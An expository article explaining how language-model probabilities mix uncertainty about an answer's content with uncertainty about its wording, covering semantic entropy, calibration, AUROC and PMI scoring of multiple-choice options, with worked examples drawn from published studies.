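# Separating uncertainty about content from uncertainty about wording and format in language model probabilities

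## What a language model's probabilities describe

A large language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Models such as GPT, Claude and Llama write their replies by picking one piece after another according to those probabilities. The probabilities look like degrees of confidence, so people often use them to decide whether to trust a reply. A reply with a probability of 0.95 seems safer than one with 0.3.

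A language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, and the same answer can be written as many different strings. Probability can be spread over answers that differ in meaning, such as Paris and Rome, which is content uncertainty, and it can also be spread over different ways of wording, labelling or laying out the same answer, which is form uncertainty. Either can make a string's probability low, so a single low probability isn't enough to tell which kind produced it.

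### From tokens to strings

A language model predicts tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The University of Washington lecture slides *Tokenization* (2026) describe byte-pair encoding, a common method for choosing the tokens. It starts with single characters, finds the neighboring pair that occurs most often in a body of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. Common words tend to become single tokens, while rare words tend to be split into several. The method chooses tokens by how often sequences of characters occur and doesn't directly use their meaning.

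For each token in the vocabulary, the network computes a score called the logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probabilities always add up to one, so any probability one token gains is lost by the others, even when the tokens lead to the same answer. The user can sharpen or flatten the distribution by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax is applied. In this example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59.

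The probability of a whole string, given the prompt, is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens. The formal definition in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) also multiplies by the probability that the text ends there. As an invented example, suppose a model is asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" has probability 0.8 as the first token, "Darwin" has 0.9 after "Charles", and the end marker has 0.5 after "Charles Darwin", because half the time the reply continues with a date or a remark. The string "Charles Darwin" then has probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. The end marker's factor lowers this probability the most, although whether the reply continues is unrelated to who wrote the book.

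Products of many small numbers soon become too small to handle, so software adds log probabilities instead. In natural logarithms, the three factors are −0.22, −0.11 and −0.69, which sum to −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36. A log probability of zero means certainty, and more negative values mean lower probability. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that longer strings tend to score worse, since each extra token can only lower the total. A common remedy is to divide the sum by the number of tokens. Kuhn and colleagues note that this had little theoretical justification at the time and amounts to assuming that uncertainty does not depend on length. That assumption is roughly true for some tasks, but in others a longer answer does indicate greater uncertainty.

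### One question, two kinds of spread

The usual measure of spread is entropy, which is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed: H = −Σ p log p. Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability and greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, a fair coin has an entropy of 0.69, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.33.

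Now ask a model, "What is the capital of France?" Kuhn and colleagues compare two sets of made-up probabilities for its replies.

| Replies and their probabilities | Entropy over strings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" 0.5, "Rome" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The first row shows real doubt about the fact. The second shows almost none, yet the entropy over strings is the same because the calculation treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as separate outcomes. These are two surface forms, or ways of writing the same answer. Together they form a meaning class, a set of strings that count as the same answer to the question, and the class has a grouped probability of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Entropy computed over such classes is called semantic entropy. Neither form reaches 0.9 by itself because each takes probability from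 the other. Researchers call this effect surface-form competition.

The example is artificial, but the situation is common. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues drew 20 replies to each of 3,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. The wording of the replies varied within one meaning on 60.7% and 58.9% of the questions for two models with further training as assistants, and on 67.1% for one without it. These figures don't measure how much probability the variation takes up, which could be very little on many of the questions.

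### What training does to the numbers

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Its probabilities approximate how often writers continue a passage in a given way, so even a perfect base model would reflect what people write, which can differ from what is true. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites earlier research that found language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a yellow banana is yellow. Grouping strings by meaning would not remove this bias, because "green" and "yellow" are different answers.

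An instruction-tuned model has had further training on instructions paired with suitable responses, usually followed by training that rewards the replies people prefer. Wagner and Abend argue that such training changes the model's task. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model of the coin should give "heads" a probability of 0.6, but a forecaster who earns a point for every correct call should always say "heads", which means giving it a probability of 1. Because rewards are given for single replies, the total reward is greatest when all the probability is on the best reply, although developers add a penalty that keeps the model near its earlier distribution. A change of prompt can cause the same shift without any change to the model. When the prompt is just "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often it follows those words in text. When the prompt is a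 question about which word is most likely to follow them, "are" should get a probability close to 1.

Reasoning models go through additional reinforcement learning (training by reward) and write out their working before they answer. The probability of the answer's tokens is conditional on that particular working, and sampling again could produce different working and a different answer. A probability of 0.99 on the final token may therefore mostly reflect the model's certainty about the last step rather than the steps before it.

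### Reading an answer off the probabilities

A readout is the rule that turns a model's output into an answer or a score. Two readouts can give different numbers for the same model and the same question. One test question in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) is how nitrogen can pass directly from the atmosphere to the lithosphere. The options, labelled A to D, are lightning, cellular respiration, air pollution and condensation.

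Scoring the option letter takes the least computation. The prompt lists the options and ends where a letter should follow, and the experimenter compares the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D". Jurafsky and Martin show a prompt that ends on an open parenthesis, which strongly suggests that a letter comes next. Without such a cue, much of the probability can go to other tokens. Suppose the four letters get 0.30, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. The mass on answer choices, meaning the total probability of the listed options, is then only 0.5, and the other half falls on tokens such as "The" or a line break. Many experimenters, including Liang and colleagues, rescale the four numbers to sum to one, which raises A to 0.6 but removes the information that half the probability was on other tokens.

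One can also leave out the letters and score each option by the probability of its text, such as "lightning" or "cellular respiration", as a continuation of the question. Labels then can't distort the result, but the score also depends on the option's length and how common its words are.

One way to score a chat model's answer is to take the probability of the first token in its reply. This works if the reply opens with the letter. If it opens with "The", the probability is that of the word "The" and reflects the chemistry only indirectly. Plaut and colleagues used a more careful method. They told the models to reply with the letter alone, searched the finished reply for the first letter followed by a period, and recorded that token's probability. When the search found neither a letter nor the text of an option, they counted the reply as wrong and gave it a score of zero. Only weaker models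 such as Falcon 7B caused much difficulty.

An experimenter can estimate an answer's probability without using token probabilities by sampling, say, 20 whole replies and taking the share that give that answer. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* that many commercial models give no access to their output probabilities, so sampling is sometimes the only choice. It requires more computation and gives a coarse estimate, since 20 replies only allow steps of five percentage points. A person or another model must also decide which replies agree. This is easy for "10 cents" and "$0.10", but Wagner and Abend ask what to do with "probably heads", and there is no obvious answer.

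Wagner and Abend prefer to have the model state a probability in words or numbers. A stated probability refers to the event, so it is not divided among different phrasings of the answer. However, it is a different quantity from the ones above, and they concede that the probabilities current models state are often poor.

### Judging a score: calibration and AUROC

A score from any readout needs to be checked against the facts. Huang and colleagues use "uncertainty" for the spread of the whole output distribution and "confidence" for the probability of one particular answer. Only confidence can be checked directly, because a particular answer is right or wrong.

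A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its answers are right. About 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 should be right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a probability of 0.9 and 75 of them are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15, and the model is overconfident. Researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence, calculate the gap in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. The result is called the expected calibration error.

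The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that an uncertainty score is higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, if two wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 0.6 and 0.3 and two right ones have 0.4 and 0.2, the wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

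A score can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Plaut and colleagues imagine a model whose probability is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong, which gives perfect ranking but poor calibration. Liang and colleagues describe the opposite case, a constant score equal to the model's overall accuracy. It has zero calibration error but is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

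The imagined model is close to what Plaut and colleagues found in 14 chat models, all from 2024 or earlier, on five multiple-choice datasets. The probabilities were consistently too high, and more accurate models were no better calibrated, but AUROC rose with accuracy, from an average of 0.52 for Falcon 7B to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. Wagner and Abend consider it a category error to measure this kind of overconfidence, since a model trained to give the best response should concentrate its probability on one guess. That may well explain why the probabilities were too high, but their order still carried information. The result covers only multiple choice, which Plaut and colleagues chose partly because it avoids a problem that occurs in free text, where one correct answer can have several valid phrasings.

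### Why use probabilities for oversight

An oversight signal is a number that helps someone decide whether an AI output or system needs checking, blocking or human review. Probabilities are an attractive candidate because the model already computes them as it writes, and they are available before anyone knows the right answer. If they were calibrated, Plaut and colleagues explain, a system that answered only when its probability exceeded 0.95 would be wrong at most 5% of the time. Even without calibration, a threshold can be useful. Plaut and colleagues ran a test that gave one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining, and minus one or minus two for a mistake. They chose thresholds using only 20 questions with known answers, and the models' scores improved substantially.

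With a threshold of 0.8 on the question about France, both replies go to a human reviewer, because the most probable string in each row of the table has a probability of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 avoids an unnecessary review of the second reply, but also lets through the first, where the model's probability is split between Paris and Rome. No threshold on the string probabilities can separate the two cases, because those probabilities are the same in both rows. Grouping the strings by meaning does separate them, since the most probable meaning has a probability of 0.5 in the first row and 0.9 in the second.

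## Theory: dividing entropy into meaning and wording

In the example about the capital of France, the entropy over strings was larger than the entropy over meanings whenever two replies shared a meaning. The difference is also an entropy, and it measures how uncertain the wording remains for someone who knows which answer the model will give.

### The split

Let *S* be the string a model produces for a prompt *x*, and *M* the meaning class of that string. If every string belongs to exactly one class, the probability of a string equals the probability of its class times the probability of that wording within the class:

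p(s | x) = p(m | x) × p(s | m, x)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Averaging over all strings, weighted by their probabilities, and reversing the sign then gives

H(S | x) = H(M | x) + H(S | M, x)

The left side is the string entropy. H(M | x) is the semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about content. H(S | M, x) is the average entropy of the wordings within each class, which measures uncertainty about form. An entropy over discrete outcomes is never negative, so semantic entropy can't exceed string entropy. *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024) states this as a lemma for groups of synonyms.

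Here are two invented models answering the question about France. Entropies are in bits (base-2 logarithms), so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 instead of 0.69.

| Model | Replies and their probabilities | String entropy | Meaning | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Paris" 0.40, "It's Paris" 0.25, "The capital is Paris" 0.25, "Lyon" 0.10 | 1.86 | 0.47 | 1.39 |
| B | "Paris" 0.50, "Lyon" 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

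For model A, the three Paris replies have a total probability of 0.90 and the Lyon reply has 0.10, so the entropy over the two classes is 0.47 bits. Within the Paris class, the wordings have shares of 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28, with an entropy of 1.55 bits. The Lyon class has only one wording and adds nothing, so the wording term is 0.90 × 1.55 = 1.39 bits. Model A favors Paris nine to one and model B favors neither city, yet A is the less certain model by string entropy.

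Longer replies make this worse, because the wording term has no upper limit. Ten independent choices between two equally likely phrasings add 10 bits, even if none of them affects the meaning. One bit of uncertainty about whether the answer is Paris or Lyon is then a small part of the total. Dividing the entropy by the number of tokens shrinks both terms by the same factor, so it doesn't separate them.

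The equation fails when a string can belong to more than one class. The general form has a third term:

H(S | x) = H(M | x) + H(S | M, x) − H(M | S, x)

The last term is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains after reading the string. Suppose a model always answers "Bush" when asked which US president went to war with Iraq. The answer could mean George H. W. Bush in 1991 or George W. Bush in 2003. If a reader finds the two equally likely, the string entropy is zero and the meaning entropy is 1 bit. A method that puts every "Bush" in one class would measure no uncertainty. *A Theory for Semantic Channel Coding With Many-to-one Source* (2023) defines an entropy over interpretations that allows for such cases, and finds that it can be higher than, lower than or equal to the string entropy.

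### The same mixture in linguistics

Linguists meet this problem from the other side. They want to know what a model has learned about grammar, and the probability of the content interferes. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a string as

p(s) = Σ p(s | m, g) p(g | m) p(m)

where *m* is the message, *g* records whether the writer expresses it grammatically, and the sum runs over both. "He went to the store" should be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", though both are grammatical, because people write about some man far more often than about a Cordelia. The message can even outweigh a mistake. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge".

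Hu and colleagues address this by comparing sentences with nearly the same message. Under their assumptions, the log probability of a grammatical sentence is roughly log p(m), and that of a version with one error is roughly log p(m) + log ε plus a constant, where ε is the small probability of an error. Subtracting one from the other removes log p(m). They tested the theory on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were positively correlated, and the correlation generally weakened as their meanings diverged. Within English pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. When the researchers pooled all the sentences and tried to separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones with a single threshold, the AUROC never exceeded 0.75, even with corrections for length and word frequency.

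This is good evidence that string probability mixes content with form, but "form" here mostly means grammatical error. To keep the mathematics simple, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has only one grammatical string. They therefore treat "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" as two messages, although they concede that the meaning is arguably the same. Measuring the wording term H(S | M, x) requires putting both sentences in one class instead.

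### Choosing the classes

Kuhn and colleagues define meaning classes by an equivalence relation. Every string is equivalent to itself, equivalence holds in both directions, and if *a* is equivalent to *b* and *b* to *c*, then *a* is equivalent to *c*. In practice, they treat two replies as equivalent if each implies the other, given the question. The question matters because "Paris" implies "The capital of France is Paris" as a reply to "What is the capital of France?", but not by itself. They acknowledge that philosophers dispute what meaning is, but argue that many of the difficulties disappear for a specific model and use. They also advise care when comparing very different models or settings.

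The use also determines how much detail matters. Asked when people first landed on the Moon, a model might reply "1969", "July 1969" or "20 July 1969". These count as one answer in a quiz about years but as three for someone compiling a calendar. A looser rule that groups replies whenever they don't conflict doesn't divide them into classes, because "1969" is compatible with both "20 July 1969" and "21 July 1969", which are incompatible with each other.

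Some methods therefore don't sort replies into classes. Liang and colleagues describe methods that link replies in a network, with a graded score for how far one implies another, and methods that place replies in a space where distance stands for difference in meaning. These can represent partial overlap between "1969" and "20 July 1969". However, the exact equation no longer applies, because it needs every string to be in one class.

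Classes can also be coarser than meanings. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information*, group meanings that lead to the same best action and show that the entropy over actions is at most the entropy over meanings. Suppose a courier firm asks for the capital only to choose a van, and one van serves both Paris and Lyon. Model A's entropy is 1.86 bits over strings, 0.47 over cities and zero over vans, while model B's is 1, 1 and zero. Neither model needs checking for this purpose. But if the firm later uses the answer to print an address, the grouping will have hidden an error that matters. Anyone who reports a semantic entropy should therefore also state which classes it assumes.

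### Replies that fit neither part

A hedge is a choice of words that also carries content. Suppose a model replies "Paris" half the time and "probably Paris" the other half. If both replies are in one class, the model has 1 bit of form uncertainty and no content uncertainty, which leaves out the doubt expressed by "probably". A strict test of mutual implication puts them in separate classes, because "probably Paris" doesn't imply "Paris". The model then has 1 bit of content uncertainty, although it never names another city. A model that always replies "probably Paris" has zero entropy under either grouping, even though every reply expresses doubt.

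Liang and colleagues put hedges and stated percentages in a separate category, as confidence expressed in the model's text. This seems better. A hedge can then count as a probability, with "probably Paris" contributing perhaps 0.7 to Paris and 0.3 to other cities, although someone has to choose the numbers.

Measured content uncertainty also depends on how the experimenter treats refusals. Suppose a model replies "Paris" half the time and "I don't know" the other half. Its content uncertainty is 1 bit if the experimenter counts the refusal as a class, and zero if the experimenter drops refusals and rescales the remaining probabilities. A reply such as "I can't help with that" may reflect only a rule about what the model should discuss, not what it knows.

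Some questions have several right answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin et al., 2026) points out that if *N* answers are equally good and a model divides its probability evenly among them, each has an uncertainty of log *N*. For example, if a model is asked to name a desert animal and divides its probability evenly among eight animals, each answer has an uncertainty of 3 bits. This uncertainty doesn't indicate ignorance, but grouping answers by meaning can't remove it, because a camel and a scorpion are different answers.

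To test how much this matters, Goloburda and colleagues built 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one accepts any of several answers (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacks a necessary detail, for instance by mentioning "that region" without naming it. Three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters correctly answered 65% to 69% of the single-answer questions and 71% to 77% of those with several right answers. However, the uncertainty scores tracked correctness less well on the questions with several right answers.

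On the ambiguous questions, the models mostly picked one reading and answered it without asking for clarification. If every sampled reply follows the same reading, the semantic entropy is low even though the question has no definite answer. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) therefore argues that answers are a poor guide to ambiguity. Answers that faithfully follow the possible readings add no information beyond the readings themselves, and in other cases the model's knowledge or random variation can hide or exaggerate the ambiguity. The paper proposes measuring the spread of the readings directly. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combined an ambiguity measure with a score based on meanings and predicted errors on TriviaQA with an AUROC of up to 0.904, although its trained models needed questions with ambiguity labels.

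In longer replies, a model also has to choose which facts to mention. Asked about Marie Curie, it may begin with her birth in Warsaw or with her Nobel Prizes. These openings differ in meaning, so the equation counts the split in probability between them as content uncertainty, even if the model would reliably give both facts when asked. Some methods for long text therefore score each claim separately and distinguish uncertainty about whether a claim is true from the choice to mention it.

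### Why this is not the aleatoric–epistemic split

Much of the literature divides uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that more data would not remove, as with the toss of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more data could supply. The standard formula imagines many models that are all plausible given the training data, each with its own parameters θ:

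H(Y | x) = E[H(Y | x, θ)] + I(Y; θ | x)

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models and measures aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between output and parameters, which measures how much the models disagree and represents epistemic uncertainty. Liang and colleagues note that large language models have too many parameters, which are often inaccessible, to approximate this distribution well.

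In the formula, *Y* can be either the string or the meaning class, so the two ways of dividing uncertainty can be combined. Each cell below describes an imaginary collection of models whose combined string entropy is 1 bit.

| | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Aleatoric** | Every model splits evenly between "Paris" and "It's Paris" | Every model splits evenly between "heads" and "tails" for a coin toss |
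| **Epistemic** | Half the models always reply "Paris", half always "It's Paris" | Half the models always reply "Paris", half always "Lyon" |

In the lower left cell, the formula gives 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty when *Y* is the string, even though all the models agree on the capital and differ only in phrasing. It gives zero when *Y* is the meaning class. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the second approach, representing replies by their meaning before separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

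Other work treats the two divisions as nearly the same. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) matches "factual" uncertainty with epistemic and "semantic" uncertainty with aleatoric, where "semantic" refers to the several meanings or continuations a prompt allows. *Semantic Energy* (2025) claims that semantic entropy captures only aleatoric uncertainty. Its example is a model that gives the same wrong answer in all five sampled replies, so its semantic entropy is zero even though it lacks the knowledge. This weakness is real, since no measure of spread can detect an error the model always repeats. But the general claim is too strong, because missing knowledge can also produce positive semantic entropy. For example, a model trained on too little text about France may answer Paris in some samples and Lyon in others.

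In *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025) attribute a model's uncertainty to four sources: the wording of the question, its ambiguity, missing knowledge, and mistakes made while generating the answer. They had models paraphrase each question, clarify it, answer it and check the answer. They estimated each source from one of these stages or from the change between stages, and tested how well each estimate identified questions that a model answered correctly less than 70% of the time. Averaged over four models, the AUROC ranged across three datasets from 0.87 to 0.96 for missing knowledge, but only from 0.50 to 0.61 for wording.

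These figures don't show that wording is harmless. Part of the high score follows from the definitions, because the knowledge estimate is the entropy of the model's own checked answers, and accuracy can hardly reach 70% if no answer has a 70% share. The wording estimate measures how much the paraphrases of the question differ from the original, not whether they change the answer. It also concerns the question's wording, so it doesn't measure H(S | M, x), which is about the wording of the reply.

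### What grouping discards

One can calculate the grouped probabilities from the string probabilities and the classes, but not the reverse. If the wording contains a clue that an answer is wrong, grouping discards that clue. The survey by Liang and colleagues extends this argument to four points at which one can observe a model's uncertainty.

As the network processes a token, each component adds an update to a running list of numbers. These updates are the innermost observation point, and their sum, the hidden state, is the next. The network converts the hidden state into token probabilities, and an outside rule groups the resulting strings by meaning. Summing the updates loses each component's individual contribution, converting to probabilities loses the overall scale of the hidden state, and grouping loses the wording.

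Whether a loss matters depends on what one wants to predict. A method that uses only meaning probabilities cannot distinguish two cases where those probabilities are the same but the outcome to be predicted differs. For example, it cannot distinguish a model that always repeats a truth from one that always repeats a mistake. Liang and colleagues describe a small model whose sampled answers to a mathematics question agree on a wrong result, while its hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

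They then measured the losses by training small classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct. They started with eight features of 20 sampled replies grouped by meaning, such as the semantic entropy and the share of replies in the largest class, then added ten features of the token probabilities, then the hidden state, and finally features of the component updates. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets: TriviaQA, PopQA (factual questions about people, places and other entities) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the AUROCs were as follows.

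| Information available to the classifier | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings only | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| Plus token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Plus hidden state | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Plus component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

Grouping by meaning discarded little useful information. Across all three models and datasets, adding the token probabilities changed the AUROC by −0.003 to +0.013. Wording can't account for all of the gain, because the gain was still 0.004 to 0.007 on MMLU, where the answers are single letters and grouping discards no wording. A likely reason is that 20 samples give only a rough estimate of the meaning probabilities, while the model's token probabilities are exact. Liang and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the wording within each meaning, H(S | M, x) in the equation, and found it only weakly related to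 correctness.

The hidden state made more difference, at least for this model, adding 0.024 on TriviaQA and 0.036 on PopQA. It helped most with confident errors, which a measure of spread is likely to miss. Using it requires a classifier trained on answers labeled right or wrong, whereas semantic entropy needs no labels but requires repeated sampling. The comparison somewhat favors the meaning features, because they use 20 extra replies while the others use a single pass over one answer. The answers were also short and factual, with little room for informative hedges, so wording may be a better guide to errors in longer replies.

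## Experiments that score fixed answer strings

A multiple-choice test usually lists only one wording of each answer. When an experimenter compares the probabilities of the listed strings, any probability the model gives to other wordings of the right answer does not count toward its score.

### The whirlpool bath and the bathtub

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "surface-form competition" in a paper of that name. Their main example is a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, about what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a model is more likely to write "Bathtub", which isn't an option. The probability that goes to "Bathtub" is taken away from "Whirlpool bath", which may then score lower than "Puddle".

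*What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) gives an invented example. The question is "Who barks?", the options are "dog" and "cat", and the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to "dog", 0.3 to "puppy" and 0.4 to "cat". Comparing only the listed options selects "cat", although the two words for a dog have a total probability of 0.6.

A correct answer in a rare wording can score lower than a wrong answer in a common one. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scores "USA" above "Canada", but it scores "Canada" higher if the test lists "U.S. of A." instead of "USA".

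### Three ways to score an option

Raw scoring uses the log probability of the option *y* given the question *x*, and length-averaged scoring divides it by the number of tokens, *n*. Holtzman and colleagues proposed a third score, domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI):

raw = log P(y | x)

averaged = log P(y | x) / n

PMI = log P(y | x) − log P(y | d)

Here *d* is a short prompt that sets up the type of answer without asking the question, such as "the answer is:". PMI measures how much more probable the question makes the option. A rare phrase has a low probability after both prompts, so the subtraction removes much of the penalty for rarity.

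One item in COPA, a test about cause and effect, begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". The short prompt is "because". After the full prompt, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log probability of about −16. When Holtzman and colleagues changed the time to 3:30, the log probability fell to about −20. The other numbers below are invented, but they give the same rankings as GPT-3's.

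| Option | After the full prompt | After "because" | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| it was crowded | −13 | −15 | 2 |
| it was 3 AM | −16 | −22 | 6 |
| it was 3:30 AM | −20 | −26 | 6 |

Raw scoring selects the crowd explanation, which is about 20 times as probable as the 3 AM explanation. PMI selects 3 AM, because the full prompt makes that explanation about 400 times as probable as it is after "because" alone, but makes the crowd explanation only 7 times as probable. Changing the time to 3:30 makes the string about 55 times less probable, although the explanation is almost the same. PMI doesn't change in this example, because the string's probability after "because" alone falls by the same factor.

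Length-averaging may work for a similar reason. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that tokenizers tend to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency, so a string's token count is a rough measure of its rarity. If this conjecture is right, it would explain why such a crude correction often helps.

### What PMI changed in GPT-3

Holtzman and colleagues used eight models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families to compare the scores on 13 datasets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. OpenBookQA and ARC contain school science questions, and the task in HellaSwag is to choose the text that continues a passage.

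| Dataset | Raw | Averaged | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

These scores show how much the scoring rule matters. With the same model and the same probabilities, a subtraction raises GPT-3's score on OpenBookQA by almost 25 points and lowers its score on ARC-Easy by 10. GPT-3 is an old model, so these results are weak evidence of what current models know.

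The losses probably occur because the wording of an option can be a clue to whether it is right. A language model wrote the wrong endings in HellaSwag, and many of them are odd even without the context, so a fluent ending is more likely to be right, but PMI discounts that fluency. In ARC-Easy, Holtzman and colleagues found many right answers that were stock phrases, which raw probability favors.

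### A test without competing answers

An improvement from PMI doesn't prove that competition caused the low raw score. To test whether it did, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the COPA questions. They scored "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so", instead of scoring the two explanations after "The bar closed because". Both scores are then probabilities of the same string. Other wordings, such as "the pub shut", still take some probability from it, but presumably a similar share in both cases.

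After the reversal, "The bar closed" had a log probability of about −12 following both 3 AM and 3:30 AM, so the exact time no longer affected the score. Raw, averaged and PMI scoring had identical accuracy across the whole reversed dataset. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that competition was the main reason the other scores had done worse than PMI.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The three scores must favor the same option on the reversed questions, because both options have the same string length and the same probability after the short prompt, and dividing by one constant or subtracting another can't change which option scores higher. A better check is whether raw scoring improved after the reversal. It improved for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one, and got worse for three, including the largest, which fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. PMI had reached 89.2% on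 the original questions. The reversed sentences may be less natural, as Holtzman and colleagues suggest, and this could have hidden some of the benefit. The test therefore doesn't show how much of PMI's advantage came from removing competition.

### Why PMI makes questions compete

PMI also does something other than correct for wording. Splitting each probability into that of the option's meaning class *G* and that of the wording within the class gives

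P(y | x) / P(y | d) = [P(G | x) / P(G | d)] × [P(y | G, x) / P(y | G, d)]

If the question doesn't affect which wording the model prefers, the last factor equals 1 and PMI removes the effect of wording completely. This leaves the probability of the meaning given the question, divided by its probability without the question. Grouping the strings would instead give P(G | x).

Suppose a model is asked what plant roots absorb most of, and it gives "water" a probability of 0.60 and "nitrate" 0.02. After the short prompt alone, the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.001. The question makes water 10 times as probable and nitrate 20 times, so PMI wrongly selects nitrate. In this hypothetical example, the error occurs even if each answer has only one wording, because water is a common answer in general.

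*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) describes this as competition among questions. By Bayes' rule, ranking options by PMI is the same as ranking them by P(x | y), the probability of the question x given the answer y. For any one answer, the probabilities of all possible questions add up to one, so an answer that suits many questions can give only a little probability to each, and PMI penalizes it. This is a reason to treat PMI as a different score with its own bias, not as an estimate of grouped probability.

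### Measuring the competition

Wiegreffe and colleagues also pointed out that accuracy can't show how much competition there was, since a new scoring rule may raise accuracy for other reasons. They defined the amount of competition as the probability that falls on unlisted wordings of the listed answers:

C = Σ [P(G_y | x) − P(y | x)]

The sum runs over the options, and G_y is the meaning class of option *y*. In the barking example, C is 0.3, the probability of "puppy".

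Calculating C exactly would require a list of every wording of every option, which nobody has. The mass on answer choices, M = Σ P(y | x), is easy to calculate and gives an upper limit. The classes' probabilities can't add up to more than one, so C is at most 1 − M. This limit assumes that no option is the beginning of another, as "2" is of "200", because M would then include the same text twice. At most 24 of the 1,140 MMLU questions in their experiments had this problem.

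The same quantity shows when competition can't have changed the prediction:

1 − M < P(top option) − P(second option)

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, leaving 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that 0.10 went to other words for a puddle, the total for that meaning would be only 0.45. The prediction would not change, because the remaining 0.10 is less than the 0.20 gap between the two answers.

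In the earlier example, the four letters had probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, which add up to only 0.5. The gap between the top two is again 0.20, which is smaller than the missing 0.5, so competition could have changed the result. It may not have, because the missing probability may be on text that supports none of the options. We can therefore use the condition to rule out competition, but not to show that it occurred.

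### More mass, lower accuracy

Wiegreffe and colleagues applied the condition to six models on OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU. Three were base models (OPT 30B and the GPT-3 versions curie and davinci), and three were instruction-tuned (davinci-instruct-beta, FLAN-T5 XXL and text-davinci-003). The researchers gave each model the question alone, with the options written out in a sentence, or with lettered options. The prompts also included up to eight solved examples.

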